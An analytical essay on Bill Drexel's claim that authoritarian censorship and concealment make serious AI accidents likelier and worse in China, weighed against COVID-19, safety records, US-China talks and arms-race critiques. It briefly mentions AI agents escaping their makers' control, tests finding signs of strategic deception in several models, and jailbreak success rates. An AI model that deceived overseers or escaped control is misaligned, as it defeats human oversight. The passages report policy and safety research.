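# Bill Drexel on authoritarianism, transparency and the risk of AI accidents

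## The 2023 argument that AI accidents are most likely in China

Bill Drexel is an American policy researcher who writes on technology and US-China rivalry. He is a senior fellow at Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Hudson Institute's *Bill Drexel* lists earlier posts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the United Nations and the American Enterprise Institute, as well as investigative research in Xinjiang. Since 2023 he has argued that a serious AI accident is more likely in China than elsewhere, and would do more damage, because of how the Chinese political system handles risk and bad news.

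An AI accident is serious, unintended harm from an AI system. Misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to plan an attack, is a separate problem, though the two can overlap. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published in August 2023, Drexel described three kinds of AI danger to Joe Webster, editor of the newsletter China-Russia Report. The first is dangerous new capabilities, such as making more sophisticated bioweapons or getting through the cyber defences of critical systems. The second is technical failure, such as a weapon mistaking a school for a bunker or a self-driving car not recognising a pedestrian. The third is unsafe integration, in which people come to depend on AI in a complex setting, such as targeting or finance, before they know how it will behave there. Most accidents would come from technical failure or unsafe integration.

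Drexel set out his case about China in May 2023 in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a Foreign Affairs article written with Hannah Kelley, then a research assistant at CNAS. The article opens with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes at an obscure power station caused the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War while most attention was on the superpowers' arms race. To show that AI could also cause large-scale harm, Drexel and Kelley cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices, and an experiment in which drug researchers' software came up with 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours. They also cite NotPetya, malware that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017 and that spread to computers across the world. Of these three examples, only the flash crash was an accident in the ordinary sense,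 and none began in China, so the case against China in particular rests on politics and history.

### The causal chain

Censorship is one of three links in the argument. Drexel and Kelley write that in the United States, news of a disaster spreads, the public becomes alarmed and safety rules follow. Their example is Ohio, where legislators were working on new rules after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in February 2023. In China, the Communist Party suppresses news of mishandled disasters and falsifies death tolls, so the public cannot demand change and nobody forces the government to learn. They call this "disaster amnesia". Business owners who don't expect to be held accountable act recklessly, and the country's safety culture (the habits and incentives that determine whether people notice, report and fix hazards) stays weak.

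Drexel and Kelley also link the risk of accidents to China's effort to catch up in AI. Theorists had long worried about a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards to avoid falling behind. Drexel and Kelley expect the race to be lopsided, because an ambitious challenger usually accepts far more risk than an incumbent. China had committed to becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on the sector. They quote Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, on the government's willingness to accept risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

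The remaining link is that officials hide problems from their superiors, because reporting them endangers their own positions. The superiors then act late or on false information, which lets a small failure grow.

Censorship and trying to catch up make an accident more likely. Concealment mainly makes an accident more severe, because it starts to matter once something has gone wrong. Hiding a near-miss also deprives engineers elsewhere of a warning, which makes another accident more likely. A reader could reject the claim that Chinese laboratories are more careless than American ones and still accept that an accident in China would be worse.

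### COVID-19

The pandemic is the article's main recent example. Drexel and Kelley suggest that it "may well have been" a high-tech accident, but nobody has established how the virus first reached people, so the case is evidence about severity and not about the chance of accidents. They write that the first recorded case in Wuhan dates from December 2019, and that seven million people had travelled freely out of the city by the time China acknowledged the risk of human-to-human transmission on 20 January 2020. Before this, the government had spent $850 million on public health mechanisms meant to prevent another cover-up like that of SARS, the coronavirus outbreak of 2002 and 2003.

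Global News' *Coronavirus* (2020) describes internal documents, obtained by the Associated Press, that show what happened in the weeks between. On 2 January national television broadcast the punishment of eight doctors for "rumour-mongering". For almost two weeks from 5 January the national Center for Disease Control registered no new cases, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and across the country. To confirm a case, doctors had to send samples to Beijing for sequencing, and hospital staff had to go through their supervisors before reporting anything higher up. In Shenzhen the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung's team confirmed the virus in six members of one family on 12 January. He said he told the disease control authorities at every level, but their internal counts did not reflect his report. It remains unclear whether local officials failed to report cases or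 national officials failed to record them.

A case in Thailand on 13 January finally prompted Beijing to act. The next day the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. On 15 January the disease control centre internally began its highest level of emergency response, and the same day the head of its emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. Xi Jinping first spoke publicly about the outbreak on 20 January, after almost a week of official silence in which the virus had infected more than 3,000 people.

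The article's mechanism explains only one of the two failures in this record. Fear and procedure hindered the flow of news to Beijing, as Drexel and Kelley would predict. But the leadership knew from 14 January and still did not tell the public for six days, and braver local officials could not have changed that. Some experts defend even this delay. Ray Yip, a former head of the American disease control agency's office in China, told the Associated Press that the government was "doing the right thing" in private and that the delay was "not an unreasonable" one.

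Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated the effect of delay in a modelling study in Nature in 2020. Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* reviews their method. They fed mobile-phone data on movement within and between 340 Chinese cities into a standard epidemic model, in which people pass from susceptible to exposed, to infectious, to recovered or isolated. They then shifted the starting dates of the travel bans, of the detection and isolation of cases, and of social distancing. Starting one week later would have tripled the number of infections. The Associated Press cites an estimate that a warning a week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds, which is the same factor of three. If infections triple each week, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by 3 to the power *d*/7, so six days of silence multiplies them by about 2.6. In a separate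 model by Yang and colleagues, which the review article *China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites, a delay of only five days tripled infections.

The models measure the effect of delay in acting, so an earlier warning would have prevented as many infections as they estimate only if the measures had followed at once. Lai's team also assumed that isolation worked perfectly once doctors had found a case, and their totals imply that China detected more than half of all infections, which is probably too high. In Beijing's favour, they estimated that without any of the measures China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February.

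Some of the seven million travellers left after the government had issued its warning. *How the Virus Got Out*, a New York Times analysis, gives about seven million for the whole of January before the travel restrictions. The mayor of Wuhan put departures before the lockdown of 23 January at five million, and location data that Kinetz (2020) analysed for the Associated Press in *Where did they go?* show a surge of outbound travel that began only on 20 January. This mistake in timing does little to weaken the argument, since by any count millions had left before the warning.

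It is harder to say how much of the pandemic's toll Chinese concealment explains. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) credits Wuhan's clinicians with diligence. It traces three routes by which the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019: a query from Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, an alert on the disease-monitoring service ProMED, and a public bulletin from Wuhan's own health commission, which the WHO's office in China spotted. The first two originated with a Chinese business publication's report on an urgent notice that the commission had sent to the city's hospitals the day before. Scientists had made the genome public by 11 January, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Most governments then did little until March, and Chinese secrecy did not cause that inaction. The panel calls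 February 2020 "a lost month". The Quint's *WHO, China ‘Could Have Acted More Quickly’: COVID-19 Probe Panel* reports that the panel, in its interim findings, faulted Beijing for slowness and also said that "far too many countries" had ignored the signs.

China's authoritarian government also did not handle the rest of the pandemic's first year badly, by its own figures. The panel lists China among the countries that contained the virus aggressively, along with New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam, and *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* gives China's reported toll for 2020 as 3.2 deaths per million people. Anyone who accepts Drexel and Kelley's point about falsified death tolls will discount that number, and it leaves out the wave that followed the end of China's zero-COVID policy in December 2022. Still, the evidence for concealment is strong for the opening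 weeks but much weaker for the crisis as a whole.

### Older disasters and the safety record

The article's other cases are brief and support different links. It uses Chernobyl to illustrate concealment, but the disaster is also a good example of disaster amnesia, because a reactor of the same type had a serious accident near Leningrad in 1975 and the authorities kept the lessons from operators elsewhere. Drexel and Kelley also use SARS to illustrate concealment. They describe a cover-up of about four months and give a toll of more than 8,000 infections and 774 deaths, but those figures cover the whole epidemic, including the months after the cover-up collapsed. In the HIV scandal of the 1990s, local officials suppressed early reports that people were catching the virus by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, and many of the officials were later promoted. The article's figure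 of at least one million infections is far above official Chinese estimates.

Drexel and Kelley illustrate China's appetite for risk with He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that babies had been born from human embryos whose genes he had edited. The example fits awkwardly because he worked in secret, more than a hundred Chinese scientists publicly condemned him within days, and a court sent him to prison. Drexel and Kelley reply that the government turned on him only after an international outcry, and that later legislation left loopholes for similar work.

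The classic evidence for the censorship link comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier work that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces elections cannot ignore them. His main contrasting example, which Drexel and Kelley also use, was the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed some 30 million people. Local officials hid the failed harvests, and the leadership kept collecting grain. But Sen and Jean Drèze also noted that India, despite its free press, lost more people to ordinary undernourishment and disease every eight years than China had lost in the famine. Publicity works well against sudden, visible calamities but poorly against harm that builds up quietly. A free press would punish an AI accident that crashed a power grid, but a slow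 accumulation of bad automated decisions might escape notice in either country.

China's safety record is the main evidence against disaster amnesia. Official figures put coal-mining deaths at nearly 7,000 in 2002 and at a few hundred a year by the end of the 2010s, although output more than doubled. The state closed small mines and held officials to targets, with little help from the press. The exact counts are open to doubt, but fatal airliner crashes are hard to hide, and Chinese airlines had none between August 2010 and March 2022. They fly mostly foreign-built aircraft under international rules for sharing accident findings. The March 2022 crash killed 132 people, and three years later the Chinese regulator had still not published a final report, which is the behaviour Drexel and Kelley describe.

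The 2011 high-speed rail collision near Wenzhou is Drexel and Kelley's weakest example. They write that the outcry led to scapegoating and had limited effects on safety, and that the authorities buried the wreckage. But the government also slowed its trains and published an investigation that blamed faulty signalling, and in the next decade the network grew several times over without another collision like it. Publicity may have been the reason, since passengers and bystanders had posted about the crash on Chinese social media and newspapers attacked the railway ministry. If so, Drexel and Kelley's general idea is still sound, and their warning that the media are far more restricted under Xi carries more weight. The Chinese record supports a narrower version of disaster amnesia, which applies where few outsiders can see the failure and the people who know the facts have reason to hide them.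 Faults inside an AI laboratory may well fit that description, and they are harder to count than deaths in a mine.

Other counterexamples are safety failures in democracies. The Indian journalist Rajkumar Keswani began publishing warnings about the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal in 1982, but in December 1984 the plant leaked gas that killed thousands. The operator of the Fukushima plant put off acting on its own estimates of tsunami height before the 2011 meltdowns, and a Japanese parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. Boeing rushed out the 737 MAX to match a new Airbus and played down a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. China's aviation regulator grounded the plane two days before the American regulator did.

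Boeing's case suggests that the pressure to catch up does produce accidents, and that an established firm in a democracy will feel it as soon as a rival pulls ahead. China's appetite for risk also varies with circumstances. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a policy that has cycled between control and growth as China's view of its own technological and economic position changed. Several of the article's own examples, such as the one-child policy, involve no rival to catch up with. The democratic cases do differ from Chernobyl or SARS in the aftermath, when parliaments and courts compelled the release of documents and published them.

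### What the opinion surveys measure

Drexel and Kelley cite an Ipsos survey as evidence that disaster amnesia has already shaped attitudes to AI. Only 35 percent of Americans thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 78 percent of Chinese respondents, the highest share in any country surveyed. These figures are correct, but they are weak evidence for disaster amnesia because results from other countries suggest that attitudes vary with economic development. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) gives 76 percent for Saudi Arabia and 70 percent for Peru, compared with 32 percent for Canada and 31 percent for France. The share in India was 71 percent. Ipsos titled its own summary *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*.

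Peru and India have had a much freer press than China, so censorship is not necessary for this kind of optimism. Saudi Arabia is the only case that suggests censorship might contribute to it, and one country is weak evidence. It too censors its media, and Voronoi's *Visualizing Global Attitudes Towards AI*, which compares the answers with national income, shows that it is almost as enthusiastic as China despite being nearly twice as rich per head.

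The survey also asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", a milder subject than fear of disaster, and its online sample in China was more urban, educated or affluent than the population, according to Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022). The gap between Chinese and American optimism has lasted. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese and fewer than 45 percent of American respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. But the essay explains the gap differently, arguing that optimism and fear can look the same from outside among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. In the interview, Kelley told Webster that optimism alone does not make China more dangerous. She was worried about the causes of that optimism, which the survey cannot identify.

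### Concessions, replies and proposals

Drexel and Kelley concede that China's drive for AI had produced no crisis when they wrote, that disasters could strike anywhere, and that the United States "in particular confronts a high risk of costly failures" because it pioneers new capabilities. The last concession deserves more than the single sentence they give it, because a country's chance of a serious accident depends on how many dangerous systems it runs as well as on how carelessly it runs each one. If American firms ran twice as many such systems as Chinese firms, an accident would be more likely in China only if the failure rate per system there were more than double the American rate. Drexel and Kelley estimate neither the number of systems nor the failure rate, so their claim that the danger is "most severe in China" is a judgement about political systems, with the technology held equal.

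They anticipate the objection that China still lags in the most advanced and therefore riskiest systems. They reply that others can steal, copy or clone an advanced model, strip out its safety features and combine it with other tools, and that Chinese companies excel at adapting foreign technology. This shows that a lag gives little protection, but it is weaker evidence that accidents are most likely in China, because a copied model is as easy to alter in any other country.

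Drexel and Kelley respond to the objection that Beijing regulates AI more readily than Washington by arguing that many of its rules serve to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. That is a fair point about motive, but a company that has to test its model's answers for political reasons still acquires people and tools for testing. In the interview, Drexel and Kelley also doubted that the few Chinese writers on AI safety had much influence. That picture was soon out of date. A year later, Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still tied to geopolitical competition.

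The article recommends that the American government and industry restrict the commercial flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, including through joint ventures and Chinese investment. It also recommends that American diplomats champion global safety standards. Finally, it calls for the United States to work with other countries to monitor advanced AI laboratories around the world, as it already monitors Chinese biolabs, nuclear reactors and space operations for accidents, and to draw up contingency plans for failures that spill across borders. Drexel told Webster that he did not expect China to keep to international norms without solid verification, which might come too late to be useful. He put more weight on monitoring and on limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, and thought American restrictions on chip exports were a start towards limiting that access.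 Kelley defended standards, saying they at least give other countries something to measure conduct against.

All of these measures work on China from outside. They could reduce what its laboratories can build, or give other governments earlier notice of a failure, but none of them would protect a Chinese engineer who reports a fault. The limits on research could do harm if officials drew them too widely, since Chinese aviation became safe partly by adopting lessons foreigners had learned from their own crashes.

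## How the warning became a case for an American lead, 2024 to 2025

Drexel turned his warning about China into advice on American strategy in two CNAS reports. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which he wrote with his colleague Caleb Withers, sorts AI risks by size and cause and identifies China as an especially likely source of catastrophe. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he concludes that the United States should build as large a lead over China as it can, because he expects little from agreements with Beijing.

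### Catastrophic and existential risk

Drexel and Withers distinguished between "catastrophic" and "existential", terms that people in the AI debate often used interchangeably. They ranked crises by how far each one stretches a government's ability to respond. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or wealth. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They wanted national security officials to concentrate on catastrophes, which are less speculative than existential events and often resemble dangers Washington already plans for, such as biological attacks, financial meltdowns and nuclear escalation.

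If mismanagement is part of what makes a crisis catastrophic, the same failure could be a disaster in a country that handles it well and a catastrophe in one that conceals it. In the 2023 article, concealment mainly made accidents worse. Under the 2024 definition, it also makes catastrophes more likely, even if Chinese engineers are no more careless than American ones.

Drexel and Withers conceded that the AI systems of mid-2024 did not yet change catastrophic risk much in any one field, at least not in obvious ways. That assessment is now out of date. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic said its model Mythos was too good at finding holes in cyber-defences to release publicly, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026).

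The report groups the sources of danger into four "dimensions" of AI safety. Three of them (new capabilities, technical failure and unsafe integration) match the dangers Drexel had described to Webster in 2023. The report adds a fourth, the conditions of AI development, which covers commercial and geopolitical pressure, poor safety cultures, low spending on safety research, a society's resilience, and engineers' fading memory of past failures.

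Drexel and Withers call the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the whole subject. They give the same three reasons as the 2023 argument: China rushes to develop AI, mismanages crises and censors news about accidents. The claim depends on these conditions of development rather than on technical faults, which can occur in the same way in any country.

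Drexel and Withers offer little new evidence for this claim. They again cite the 2022 Ipsos survey, COVID-19 and the Great Leap Forward, and add China's commercial satellite launches, its infrastructure projects abroad and its recent record in space and biotechnology. These precedents broaden the historical case, but none is an observation of an AI laboratory, and Drexel and Withers don't quantify "outsized". They acknowledge signs of growing interest in AI safety in China. Drexel had commented on one in November 2023, when Chinese scientists joined a public warning about advanced AI around the time of a British AI summit. He told Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and that the scientists had perhaps cleared this one with officials. If so, some officials may have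 shared the concern.

In the 2024 report, Drexel and Withers write that because challengers take more risks, Beijing's sense of being behind could raise the overall danger of a catastrophe even while the American lead benefits the United States. That observation is awkward for Drexel's recommendation, ten months later, to extend the lead as far as possible. He does regard near-equal capabilities as hazardous, and he could reply that a challenger takes fewer chances once it has fallen far behind. But that reply needs evidence of how far behind a challenger must fall before it gives up instead of taking more risks.

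### From safety culture to the spread of American AI

*Promethean Rivalry* covers four fields in which Drexel thinks American and Chinese choices about AI will affect the whole world. He rates the potential for cooperation between the two countries as "negligible" on the use of AI to strengthen state power, "low" on both the norms of warfare and genetic engineering, and "medium-low" on catastrophic risk.

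Drexel's concern about catastrophic risk begins with the use of AI in biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear systems, where one failure could cascade into a global crisis. He also worries that AI agents could escape their makers' control, as the NotPetya malware did when it rebounded on Russia. The United States and China can influence these risks through diplomatic agreements, international industry forums and the safety cultures of their own AI sectors. Of these, Drexel thinks China's safety culture, which he considers deficient despite the government's regulations, is probably the greatest source of risk. He also thinks countries export their safety cultures. If a country that adopts Chinese AI also adopts Chinese safety habits, "simply outcompeting China" in spreading the technology may do more good than a limited safety agreement.

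The inference holds only if American systems are safer and stay safer after export. Christina Knight and Scott Singer's Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) cites American government tests that provide some evidence that they are safer. In those tests, standard techniques for getting round a model's controls drew harmful responses from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. But the tests measure resistance to deliberate misuse, so they provide little direct evidence about accidents.

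It is less clear that a product's safeguards stay in place when it is exported. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that anyone who downloads an open model can modify it without its developer's knowledge, which makes the original safeguards hard to maintain. Almost all Chinese models are open, and since July 2025 the American government has encouraged American companies to release open models too. Even if American companies won every foreign market, Chinese laboratories would still work as before at home.

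Drexel's other reason for preferring diffusion is that American talk of risk alienates the countries Washington wants to win over. Poorer countries are less able to cope with a serious AI failure, but many hope to use AI for development and have been sceptical of American leaders' emphasis on existential risk. Some fear that strict safety regimes would keep them from using AI fully, much as the nuclear order divided states into haves and have-nots. Beijing has encouraged this fear at Washington's expense. Drexel concludes that the United States should promote AI's benefits and say less about its dangers.

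The enthusiasm that Ipsos found in India and Peru fits this account. But *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of pausing AI development while demanding that the West share its AI with poor countries, so China has not won goodwill by keeping quiet about risk. Developing countries may mind being shut out of the technology more than hearing about its dangers. If so, the United States could address their complaint by offering access, without staying silent about safety.

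### Geneva and the nuclear statement

When Drexel published *Promethean Rivalry*, American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting devoted to AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to talks at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and that the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". China had long opposed American export controls on advanced chips.

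Later accounts are harsher. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the Chinese side refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the chip controls. Knight and Singer blame a mismatch, in which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, but that description is too simple. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries in its delegation, as well as the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, though officials from technical ministries are not necessarily experts. The same statement describes an exchange of views on how each country approaches AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with a flat refusal to discuss it.

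Neither government had expected much from the talks. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) describes a meeting of mid-level officials that was not meant to produce a substantive outcome, so the lack of one is weak evidence that cooperation is impossible. China's attempt to tie safety to chips is better support for Drexel's argument, because it suggests that Beijing saw the talks as a chance to bargain over trade.

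Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first such statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that the Chinese are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing would separate Beijing from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. He considers the statement proof that the two countries can manage risks together while they compete.

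MacCarthy and Schonander read the statement more modestly. In their view, it was not a formal agreement, and neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge, and the negotiators settled only when and where to say so. On either reading, Beijing endorsed a common position while the chip controls remained in force, which had seemed unlikely after Geneva. But the statement provides no way to check compliance and does not address how governments should report an accident, so "medium-low" is a fair summary of what diplomacy had achieved.

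### The case for cooperation

Knight and Singer share much of Drexel's view of Chinese safety work. They write that China lacks America's technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks, because its regulators and companies have focused on politically sensitive content. They see this as a reason to cooperate, since a model from either country could do harm anywhere. They also think China is improving. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of severe risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several.

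They propose that the two countries share how they test models but keep the results to themselves. Experts could compare ways of organising red teams, which attack a model's controls to find weaknesses. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies in which people of varying skill attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment, to measure whether AI helps them. Each side would withhold the specific tricks that make a model misbehave. Talks on safeguards would cover external tools such as content filters, but nothing that requires access to a model's inner workings.

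This design avoids Drexel's objection that China would not keep to international norms without verification, because the United States would not be relying on a Chinese promise. However, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* cites Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who said it is hard to distinguish data for monitoring safety from information that helps develop AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also warns that much safety technology is dual use. But it finds that earlier contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety technology. The lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan even when circumstances were favourable, which is an argument for starting AI talks before they can achieve much.

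Knight and Singer also draw a more hopeful lesson from the case of the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui than Drexel and Kelley did. They stress that after the foreign outcry, China outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes, required central approval for human gene-editing research and set up a national ethics committee. They add that China's rules now resemble Western ones "at least on paper".

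In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined how much government and company documents from the two countries agree about AI. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They read them line by line in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two researchers independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also key differences, and "weak" that most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

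| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

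Negotiators could discuss reliability and testing, where there is agreement. But overlap is weak on information disclosure, the subject closest to Drexel's argument. The strong overlap on transparency concerns what users learn about a system and would not require a company to make an accident public.

Some of the moderate overlaps have probably grown. One Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. By September 2025, the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The American side of the comparison is out of date because it relies heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that documents may not show how rules work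 in practice. Drexel claims that China's safety culture is poor despite its rules, so comparing written rules cannot refute him.

### What Drexel still recommends

*Promethean Rivalry* includes diplomacy among its seven recommendations. It urges the United States to continue and expand its efforts to set norms for military AI, for AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, for AI safety. It also proposes a political declaration on the responsible use of AI in biotechnology. But Drexel rejects a strategy that depends on Beijing's cooperation, and he tells American officials to expect little substantive progress from talks with the Chinese.

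Drexel's dispute with the advocates of cooperation is therefore narrower than it appears. Sullivan wants sustained, senior-level talks, but also worked in government to preserve the American lead. Knight and Singer expect the two countries to keep competing fiercely, and MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for promises about safety. They differ from Drexel mainly in how much they think technical talks can achieve and how openly they want Washington to discuss risk.

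His own position changed more between 2023 and 2025. He went from supporting open promotion of global safety standards to favoring quieter diplomacy, and from seeking limits on China's access to dangerous technology to a broader aim of outpacing China in computing power, data, talent and institutions. In 2024, Drexel and Withers still urged Washington to plan for AI catastrophes abroad and strengthen American resilience. The seven recommendations of 2025 include neither contingency planning nor the monitoring of foreign laboratories. A larger American lead would not replace either, because other governments would still depend largely on Beijing for early news of an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

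## The objection that warnings about China feed an arms race

If the United States treats Chinese AI as a threat it must outpace, American companies and officials have a reason to hurry, and AI may become less safe everywhere. Most people who make this objection do not mention Drexel, but Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, do. Their *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for dropping safety standards that American engineers established during the Cold War. The works it cites for this way of thinking include Drexel and Kelley's *Behind China's Plans to Build AI for the World* (Politico Magazine, 2023).

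Their argument depends on the idea of a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone has to act and below which people may accept the danger. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers also set thresholds for individual safety systems. On one common scale, a system at the lowest level may fail up to once in every ten times operators need it, and a system at the highest level no more than once in 10,000. Starr thought that experts should measure risks but that in a democracy they should not decide how much risk is acceptable.

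Khlaaf and Myers West write that no public body has set such thresholds for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have in effect set their own. They add that these groups have changed the meaning of established terms such as "safety case", which used to mean a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI companies now use the term for claims that, for example, a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving any number. General tests of a model's abilities cannot show that it is safe for choosing military targets. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that rushing such models into the armed forces could leave the United States weaker against China, partly because the models give attackers new ways into military systems.

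This charge does not fit Drexel and Kelley's 2023 Foreign Affairs article, which Khlaaf and Myers West do not cite. In it, Drexel and Kelley ask governments to take accidents more seriously. One danger Drexel described that year, relying on AI for targeting before anyone knows how it will behave, is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's main worry. The charge fits the Politico article slightly better. There, Drexel and Kelley warn that China is building AI systems abroad while the West discusses rules, and they want Washington to help other countries develop AI with training, tools and infrastructure. They are calling for faster adoption, but not for lower standards.

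The objection applies best to *Promethean Rivalry*, where Drexel calls for the largest possible American lead and less emphasis on risk. He doesn't propose weaker testing, but a government that plays down AI's risks will find it harder to defend a threshold that delays a useful system.

### How the race affects safety rules

American officials cite the race as a reason to accept more risk. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI quickly and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to an article in Lawfare. Alignment here means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. The same article quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers.

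Companies have made similar arguments for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal.

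This history does not show that the Chinese threat is imaginary, because lobbyists can use true claims too. People also use the claim to support different policies. Anthropic cites competition with China to support tight controls on chip exports, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Transformer's main funder also supported two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that helped shape the Biden administration's chip restrictions, so critics and supporters of the race share some funders.

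The evidence about China matters more for Drexel's argument. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If that is common, American rhetoric may worsen the weak safety culture that Drexel wants the United States to guard against. But this is a single remark, and nobody has measured the effect.

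Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes the general case in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warning that unrestrained competition is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development would shorten the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. She thinks the main danger is miscalculation during that period.

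### Whether there is a race to win

Some critics doubt that either country can win an AI race. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent decades working in and with China, rejects the idea of a finish line. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society, he writes that AGI would be an evolving set of technologies that rivals could copy, and he points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also thinks the two countries have different goals, with American companies pursuing AGI while China tries to spread "good enough" AI through its economy.

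Graylin's best evidence is that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed the sale. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said the chips were about twice as good as Huawei's, so a government desperate to reach AGI first would have taken them. China preferred to protect its own chipmakers. But a patient competitor might do the same, since a country that makes its own chips is safe from American export controls.

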